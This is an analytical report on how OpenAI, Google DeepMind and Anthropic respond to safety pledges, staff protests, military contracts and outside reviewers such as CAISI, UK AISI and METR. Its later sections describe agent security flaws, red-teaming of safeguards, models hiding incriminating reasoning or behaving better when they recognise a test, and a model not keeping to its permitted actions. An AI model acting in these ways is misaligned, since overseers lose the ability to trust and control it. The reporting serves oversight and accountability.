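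OpenAI turned down requests for compute from a team that was far below the promised level, and the difficulty of using the full 20% can't explain why. A team of about 25 people might have struggled to make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute, and running processors just to reach a percentage would have been wasteful. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

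### How far the witnesses can be trusted

OpenAI's pledge is documented, but the only evidence that the company fell short of it is what people have said. Its quarterly compute budgets would settle the matter, and nobody has published them.

Leike, a named witness with first-hand knowledge, wrote on X on 17 May 2024 that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His posts confirm a shortage but not its size, since a team that had received most of its 20% could also have struggled at times.

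The half-dozen people who spoke to Fortune did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. The equity was at risk under exit agreements that OpenAI was just beginning to abandon. They agreed that the team had received far less than the pledge, but disagreed about when the trouble began, which makes it less likely that they were all repeating one person's story. Four people gave The New Yorker a figure almost two years later, but some of them may also have spoken to Fortune. The two articles could therefore rest on as few as six anonymous people, many of whom had probably seen OpenAI close their own team and had reason to resent it.

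The evidence for Murati's answer is weaker. The magazine paraphrased a private exchange and, in the quoted passage, did not identify its source. Leike spoke to the reporters on the record about other things and may well have been the source, in which case the account is one side's memory of the conversation.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. In The New Yorker, it disputed the researchers' belief that it was reserving better hardware for work that made money. The quoted passages contain no denial of the 1–2% figure or of Murati's answer. OpenAI could have stated what share of the July 2023 base went to alignment without revealing the size of that base, which it may want to keep from competitors. If it had kept its promise, it would have had good reason to do so. The shortfall was therefore very probably real and large, though its exact size is uncertain.

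### OpenAI's answers after May 2024

By the time Fortune published its report on 21 May, OpenAI had told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The most obvious remedy, giving the team the compute it had been promised, was no longer possible.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already answered Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. Kahn described their approach as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about making future, more powerful ones safe. Researchers can study an existing model's faults directly, which is a good reason to spend compute on testing, but OpenAI had promised to support a different kind of safety work.

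In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about safety and asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment. Like many others, they described it as 20% of the company's computing resources, omitting that it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI replied that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment still stood and "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman posted much the same on X.

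OpenAI had a point about the recipients, because it had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it described the purpose more broadly than it had in the 2023 pledge, which was for the alignment of superintelligence. "AI safety" also covers ordinary work on current products, so OpenAI could count the compute it uses to train ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, which it would need to do anyway to sell the product. OpenAI also did not say in its reply how much of the pledged compute it had already delivered.

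The reply is also hard to reconcile with insiders' accounts. If OpenAI had always meant the compute for the whole company, Murati could simply have told Leike that other teams were receiving the rest. She reportedly told him something quite different. Leike, who had co-written the announcement, evidently believed his team was entitled to more than it was getting.

Publicity failed to secure the promised compute, but in the same week of May 2024 it led OpenAI to give up its ban on criticism by former employees. Removing a contract clause cost the company little, and former employees could check whether they had received the email releasing them. The compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to The New Yorker, and only OpenAI could verify that it had been delivered. Press coverage gave the company a much stronger reason to say that the pledge still stood than to spend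 the money.

Staff departures were no more effective. OpenAI had once abandoned a fundraising scheme, the "countries plan", after several employees talked about quitting, but this time both of the team's leaders left and the company closed the team.

### The Musk trial and the 2027 deadline

OpenAI does not appear to have published any figure since then for the compute it uses for alignment or for safety more broadly. The best chance of getting one was probably the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Two of the people who knew most about the team's compute, Sutskever and Murati, gave evidence. Sutskever was a witness, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers cited Murati's testimony when they questioned Altman.

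But the trial was about other promises. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had ever promised the company would remain a nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also discouraged wider arguments, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," as quoted in AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

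Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on a team that prepared for the risks of AGI, came closest to addressing the 20% pledge. She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Under cross-examination, she accepted that developing commercial AI required computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, did not mention the 20% in its report of her testimony. It also reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and Superalignment. Fortune had reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024, so either she or the reporter probably conflated the two closures.

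*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reported that several other witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. The jury then rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge, though the transcripts and exhibits may contain more about it than reporters covered.

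Publicity exposed the shortfall, but no public evidence so far shows that it led OpenAI to deliver the missing compute. OpenAI can still say that it has time, because the pledge, read literally, runs until July 2027. The company's growth also makes the pledge easier to keep each year. In the example that began with 100 units, the most generous reading required 80 unit-years of work. If OpenAI did none of it for three years and had 1,000 units by the fourth, it could do all of it that year with 8% of its compute. If the pledge meant 5% a year, it would need only 2%.

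OpenAI may already have used the pledged amount of compute on safety, if it counts everything it now calls safety. To show that it had kept its original promise, it would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for research on aligning superintelligence.

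## The Google DeepMind staff letter against military contracts

In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking the lab's leaders to stop armed forces from using its technology. Like the researchers who wanted the computing power OpenAI had promised, they wanted their employer to keep commitments it had already made. The letter leaked that August, but Google made no known concession. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge on weapons and surveillance, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. OpenAI faced similar criticism over its own Pentagon agreement and offered new wording within three days.

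### DeepMind's promises and Project Nimbus

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. They hoped an independent ethics board would oversee the technology, but the board met only once, according to TIME, and Google soon replaced it with its company-wide AI Principles.

Google wrote those principles in 2018, the year of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It promised not to build weapons or other technology meant mainly to injure people or help others injure them, according to Data Center Dynamics. It also ruled out surveillance that violated accepted international norms. These principles were narrower than the 2014 promise because they restricted what Google built but still let it sell general-purpose AI to an army. Google later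 included DeepMind's technology in its cloud products, which military customers could buy.

One of those customers was Israel's defence ministry. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. In April 2024 TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract with the ministry under Nimbus. Google said it did not aim its Nimbus work at secret or military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence. But several Google workers told the magazine that the company sees little of what government customers do on its servers, so it may have been unable to check this.

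### What the staff asked for, and the answer they got

About 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the letter, which was dated 16 May 2024. They wrote that they took no position on any particular conflict, though they linked to the April report on Nimbus and to articles about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They argued that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers conflicted with Google's principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether such organisations were using Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a new body to prevent military use in future.

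Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms of service. Her statement about DeepMind's own work did not address the complaint, which concerned what customers did with technology DeepMind had built for other purposes. The terms of service addressed it only if Google could tell when a customer broke them.

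Management therefore heard the concern and declined to act on it. TIME had seen the letter and notes of Ibrahim's answer, so the private stage of this case is better documented than most. TIME relied on four unnamed people for its report that Google had met none of the demands by August. In its statement to TIME, Google defended its existing policy and mentioned no new steps.

Nothing on record suggests that the leak changed this. When DeepMind staff in Britain began a union campaign in May 2026, they were still asking for an independent ethics body and an end to military use. One told Computer Weekly (*Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*) that leaders had repeatedly assured staff that Israel used their work only for administrative purposes. Google may have tightened a contract without announcing it, but it would have had good reason to tell its own staff.

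### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained why in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025), and wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) reported another reason, that the technology had evolved since 2018.

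These reasons explain why Google wanted more freedom to work with governments, but they explain less well why it had to drop a ban that covered only surveillance in breach of accepted norms. Google may have wanted to remove the text its critics kept quoting, since the DeepMind signatories had relied on it nine months earlier. This is conjecture, and Google had plenty of commercial reasons to make the change even if nobody had written to it.

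### OpenAI's agreement and its quick amendment

A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI developers to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to lift its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had told staff that afternoon only that a deal was emerging.

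That left employees almost no time to object in private, and no private objection to this deal is on record. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reported that, before the announcement, 96 employees had signed an open letter urging OpenAI's leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI signed the deal despite this public pressure, though it said its contract ruled out both uses the employees feared. The case is therefore not evidence that OpenAI ignored a private concern.

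OpenAI said it made the agreement because the US military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the AI companies. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the deal, quoted the relevant passages of the contract, including one that barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The limit to private information was a weakness, because government agencies can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the original wording left such purchases open.

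Over the weekend there were calls for a boycott, and Anthropic's chatbot rose to the top of Apple's App Store. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and on Monday 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. The first bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. OpenAI also said it had been assured that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement, but neither clause includes that assurance.

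Altman apologized mostly for haste, telling employees that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on Friday and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded more, saying the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance that AI might make possible.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the new language significantly improved the terms on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" may also allow the military to collect Americans' data while watching someone else. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned after the amendment. She wrote that the company had not sufficiently defined its guardrails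 before announcing the deal (Michigan Public, 2026).

The day after OpenAI published the clauses, Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed them. If they did sign, the contract changed substantively, and the link to public criticism is strong. The change came within three days and filled the gap critics had identified, and Altman himself connected it to how much attention the subject had received. But employees were arguing about the deal at work while users were deleting the app, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which worried Altman more.

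### Google's turn

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had meanwhile been trying to influence Google from the inside. In January 2026 he began looking for ways to persuade it to stop selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, his account of the campaign, describes how he later also tried to prevent an unrestricted military deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a shorter Substack post under his online name, turntrout, he wrote that leaders let his proposal "wilt unattended until Google signed the deal". Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* also reports his claim that senior management had insisted Google would not sign.

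Turner describes his own efforts first-hand and under his own name. His account of what managers told him is harder to assess. In the full essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he warns that readers cannot verify his characterisations and should weigh them accordingly. If managers did give that assurance, it may have done more harm than a refusal, because staff who believed it had less reason to organise while the terms could still change.

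Word of the negotiations leaked, and on 27 April the organisers of an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that more than 600 employees had signed it. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents. The signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported their main argument, that Google cannot monitor its AI on a classified network cut off from the internet, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word for how it was used.

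That same week, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report by The Information that the deal excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Google publicly explained the deal by saying it was "proud" to provide AI services in support of national security, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*.

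Turner, who resigned in June, considered these restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms it had to every developer, so if he is right, the concession that critics won from OpenAI did not extend to Google.

### The union and another nondisparagement clause

On 5 May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's roughly 1,000 British staff. The bid had the backing of 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind, but there had been no vote among employees generally (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Several headlines wrongly said that the staff had voted to unionise. The campaigners also wanted Google to restore its 2018 pledge and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

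Google rejected the staff's move to unionise two weeks later but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. In a WIRED report summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a CWU officer complained that management had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith from the start and listened to staff on both sides.

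Even a recognised union might not get a say over military contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) pointed out that British law limits union influence to matters such as working conditions, and Google takes the same position. The unions may have a better chance of winning a right to refuse certain projects, since that looks more like a working condition than a ban on a customer does.

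The campaign's one apparent gain concerned employment agreements, not military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October after three years and told the BBC that she was ashamed to work at Google. Google responded that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori also made public her employment agreement, which forbade her for life from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that the company was looking to amend such clauses, including in existing contracts, as a result of her campaign.

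This closely resembles OpenAI's reversal over its exit agreements, though so far DeepMind at most intends to make the change. Steinhorn writes for a newsletter sympathetic to organised labour and does not quote Google confirming it. If the report is accurate, DeepMind still had a lifelong ban in its contracts more than two years after the OpenAI scandal, and moved to change it only when one of its employees published the text.

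### Why one contract moved and the other did not

Neither company has explained its choice in a way that would settle this, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

OpenAI could address its critics' objection by fixing a gap in one sentence and still keep its contract, but Google's staff wanted the company to turn down military work. Microsoft, like OpenAI, made only a limited change. It stopped providing some services to one Israeli unit after journalists had traced specific data to its servers. The 2024 DeepMind letter did make one modest request, for an investigation into who was using Google's cloud, but an investigation might have produced the details that critics needed.

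The Pentagon could also easily accept OpenAI's amendment because it had maintained throughout that it did not intend to spy on Americans. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". A refusal would have been riskier for Google. By April it had seen the government cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits, and it had much other federal business to protect, including supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's unclassified networks and a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract.

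A company's loss from making the particular change probably matters more than the total value of the contract. OpenAI's earlier Pentagon contract, from 2025, was worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). That is far less than Nimbus, but OpenAI didn't give up any of that money.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, several resigned, and Google let the whole contract lapse, which is evidence against the theory that companies concede only small things. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) and Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their bargaining power. Steinhorn's sources believe DeepMind's researchers are still so hard to replace that managers fear losing them. Both could be true, since Google may worry about a mass departure and still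 accept losing a few objectors. The 2026 letter also had far fewer signatures than the 2018 petition, and rivals had already agreed to the same kind of work.

OpenAI's critics also had the advantage of being able to read the clause. The company published it a day after making the deal, and lawyers and researchers spent the weekend criticizing it in detail. The Google employees who signed the April letter had not seen the contract they were objecting to, and the press reported its main terms only after Google had agreed to them.

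## Changes companies made after private approaches, without a public campaign

In the summer of 2025 a US government team privately told OpenAI about two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI says it fixed both within one business day. There is no sign that a reporter had asked about the flaws or that anyone had campaigned over them. If OpenAI's account is right, it disproves the claim that AI companies never act on private concerns until they become public.

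Other private approaches also worked, at least in part. Most came from government testers and outside reviewers whom the companies had invited to look for problems, an advantage that Shane Jones and the staff who wrote to Google DeepMind's leaders did not have. Almost everything known about these approaches comes from the companies or the reviewers, and both have an interest in showing that the cooperation was useful.

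### Flaws that government testers found

The team came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the institutes had found in their systems.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where that person had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws harmless, but it later built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. Its testing continued after the product's release, so a slow repair could have left customers exposed.

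OpenAI had strong reasons to fix these flaws whoever reported them. A product that lets strangers into customers' accounts is hard to sell, and nobody at the company gained from leaving the flaws in place. CAISI's findings plainly affected user accounts, so even the Microsoft staff who closed Jones's first report would probably have acted on something similar. The quick repair shows that a private report can be enough when it describes a fault the company already takes seriously, as software companies have long done with security flaws. It is weaker evidence about cases where the company disputes that anything is wrong.

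The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the two teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, provided models with some restrictions removed, and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI says it "triaged" (sorted by urgency). Some led to repairs in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the systems that screen conversations. OpenAI does not say how many led to no change.

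OpenAI was preparing two launches that summer and ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, so it would have improved those safeguards without the institute. But OpenAI attributes specific repairs to the institute's findings, including a set of faults in how it had configured the product, and this is the best evidence that the reports made a difference.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of its classifiers, separate systems that watch for attempts to misuse its models. The institutes found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched several. After one finding, it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking the single attack, which probably took more work than any other repair in either company's account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took, and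 it was still using one recent finding to improve its safeguards when it published.

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and points to the same posts. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the one-day repair. But CAISI knew when it had sent its report, and NIST was willing to refer readers to OpenAI's post. That is enough evidence to reject the strong form of the claim, which would be false even if the repair had taken a month.

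### METR's advice on OpenAI's open-weight model

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and modify it and OpenAI cannot take it back. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to find out whether an attacker could push it past the "High" danger level in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and other outsiders to criticise its method.

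METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. OpenAI had limited reviewers to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR's role did not include judging whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table of the results adds up to eight. METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations done and the sixth partly done. Among other things, OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version of a test that had overestimated their performance, and it explained the money, skill and data it assumed an attacker would have.

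OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, 12 of them urgent, and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. These totals are inconsistent with METR's count of its own 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, because the other reviewers would then have made only five recommendations but six urgent ones. The two organisations must have counted differently, so the adoption rate is only roughly half.

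OpenAI did not fully accept the urgent recommendation to set out clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". It replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that takes into account test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again after seeing OpenAI's published paper, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

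OpenAI may have had a fair reason not to publish fixed thresholds. METR itself acknowledged that they are hard to keep when new tests appear, and suggested that a developer could instead show reviewers updated thresholds before each round of testing. But a published threshold would have let outsiders say that a model had crossed it, unlike the recommendations OpenAI adopted, which provided better test data and helped the company do what it already meant to do.

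The public account of this refusal is also incomplete, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to delete a passage comparing an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. METR had used that comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria.

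The review led to substantive changes in OpenAI's tests and in what it published about them. OpenAI concluded that even its most dangerous versions had not reached "High", and released the model.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 20 August, along with material it did not plan to publish. The report and METR's review came out on 28 October.

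METR's most productive question was about how training might have affected the reasoning that Claude can write out before it answers. Anthropic partly relied on reading that reasoning to detect bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for what it writes there may learn to leave the incriminating parts out. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about this. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

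Microsoft had also misjudged what its own records would show, but it looked again only because of a newspaper investigation, whereas Anthropic did so because a reviewer asked a precise question in private. However, Anthropic had invited METR to ask such questions, and it had far less to lose from this kind of admission than Microsoft would from cutting off a military customer.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that drafting the report and working with METR and an internal review team had "supported changes to our alignment-related practices", including changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning a more faithful record of how it reached its answer. "Supported" is a cautious word, and Anthropic may already have been planning the changes. Bowman and colleagues added that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews.

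An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues with the report, and the published version lists nine and three. The difference doesn't equal the number of corrections, because METR added some issues between the two versions and Anthropic dealt with others in conversation. METR had published a tally of the recommendations OpenAI adopted and refused, but it did not publish one for Anthropic.

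Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent it a draft review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The two significant issues were that Anthropic had considered mainly one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals, and that it had not said clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

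A company can fix problems like these in a week by rewriting paragraphs. METR also recommended changes that would take more work, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly all of its use. Anthropic's response to that advice would be a better test of whether private approaches work than its clarification of an argument. But METR published its review only days after the revision, too soon to tell whether Anthropic would follow the advice.

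The revision also did not resolve METR's main objection. METR thought Claude might recognise that it was being tested and behave better as a result, which would make Anthropic's tests less reassuring. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it was confident of this partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

A second report on Opus 4.6 concerned the risk that the model could automate scientific research. Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold for concern. Five had at first given answers that suggested it might, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assumed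 that Anthropic would correct the published summary, but it had not yet done so when the review appeared in May.

METR had more serious objections to the survey. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR (2026) therefore found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic only had to change a sentence to correct the miscount, but it would have needed new evidence to meet the larger objection.

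### Reviewers who can publish

METR's drafts, questions and calls with Anthropic were private, but Anthropic knew that METR intended to publish a list of its disagreements, sorted by seriousness. Anthropic could expect publicity if it ignored those disagreements, much as Meta could when reporters sent it questions about its chatbots.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's two 2026 reviews of its reports. But it had agreed that METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. Anthropic did not use the veto, even when METR found its evidence inadequate. OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of its model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

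The wish to avoid public criticism explains Anthropic's revisions less well than it may seem. In 2026 METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised reports, and recommended that people read its review of the original, so correcting the text did not keep the criticism from being published. Anthropic could still hope that readers would notice the improvement, and a company that asks for a review presumably wants some of the advice.

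A reviewer who depends on companies for access may also use the right to publish sparingly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve it. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced this arrangement and how hard it resisted deletions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

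METR's engagements with Anthropic were therefore only partly private, so they are weaker evidence against the strong form of the claim than CAISI's report to OpenAI. But they were far from a public campaign. METR did not ask anyone to boycott Anthropic or write to a senator, and the company had several weeks to respond before outsiders could read the criticism.

### Staff who talked of quitting

Employees argued against OpenAI's "countries plan." Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, drawing on the New Yorker's article about Sam Altman, recounts how the plan was proposed in 2017. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had just suggested ways to avoid an international arms race when Greg Brockman, now the company's president, proposed enriching it by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other. One idea was to start a bidding war for OpenAI's technology.

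Hedley hoped the idea would go away, but executives grew more excited about it and discussed it with at least one potential donor, according to several people involved and documents from the time. Jack Clark, then the policy director, told the magazine that the aim was to make it risky for any country not to fund OpenAI. A junior researcher recalled hearing about the plan at a company meeting and thinking it was insane. Later that month several employees talked about quitting, and OpenAI abandoned the plan. Hedley thought Altman had always given more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of war.

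OpenAI disputes much of this. It called the magazine's description of the discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, and thezvi notes Brockman's claim that he was not serious. But OpenAI very probably did discuss the plan seriously, because Hedley and Clark are named witnesses who worked on policy at the time, and the reporters also had documents. Clark later helped found Anthropic, a competitor, so his account warrants some caution.

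The evidence that staff stopped it is weaker. Hedley was describing how he thought Altman made decisions, and nobody has published a message in which an executive gives the threat of resignations as the reason. It is also unclear whether employees told executives they might resign or only discussed it among themselves. Executives may instead have dropped the idea because the potential donor disliked it, or because they realized that governments were unlikely to bid for the work of a small research group.

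If the staff did stop it, they did so without publicity, since the public account cited here appeared about nine years later, in 2026. OpenAI gave up only a plan, which is easier than giving up a signed contract. In 2017 it also had little besides its researchers. By 2024 it had a popular product and far more money, and the resignations of both leaders of the Superalignment team did not secure the computing power OpenAI had promised.

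### Decisions that followed a company's own tests

AI companies sometimes hold a model back because of what their own tests show. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal deployment, after the pause had already ended. In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

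Neither decision followed a public campaign for that step, so both count against the idea that AI companies act only when outsiders force them to. But they are weak evidence of how a company treats somebody else's concern, because no account identifies a person who raised one and had to persuade the company. The employees who ran the tests presumably reported the results to their managers, which is a private channel, but one the company set up to get this information.

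The earlier pause is the better evidence of voluntary restraint, because the public learned of it only afterwards. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during heavy press attention to the safety of its models, when releasing a model that later misbehaved would have damaged the company unusually badly. It may have made the same decision with less press attention, but the timing makes it impossible to rule out publicity as part of the reason.

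### What the successes have in common

The private approaches that worked have more in common with each other than with those that failed at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. The costs in the table are rough judgements because no company has published figures.

| Private approach | Result | Cost of the change | Agreed channel? | Could the critic publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute, on ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI repaired two flaws | Low | Yes | Unclear |
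| UK institute, on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Several repairs | Moderate | Yes | Unclear |
| Both institutes, on Anthropic's classifiers | Patches and one redesign | Moderate | Yes | Unclear |
| METR, on OpenAI's open-weight tests | Eight or nine of 17 recommendations adopted | Low | Yes | With OpenAI's approval |
| METR, on Anthropic's risk reports | Corrections, and support for changes to training | Mostly low | Yes | Yes, subject to a veto in 2026 |
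| OpenAI staff, on the "countries plan" | OpenAI dropped the plan | Uncertain | No | Not known |

Nearly all the successful critics pointed to a specific fault. That helped, but it was not enough by itself. Jones gave Microsoft the exact prompts that produced bad pictures, and Jan Leike asked OpenAI for a resource it had promised in writing, but neither private approach succeeded.

The low cost of the changes probably mattered more. Apart from the staff who opposed the "countries plan", which might have raised money, none of these critics asked a company to give up revenue or cancel a launch. OpenAI's 14-day limit excluded expensive requests from METR's review from the start. Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards is the main exception to this low cost, and the limit on teenagers' use of user-made bots that Meta's staff won in late 2024 is another.

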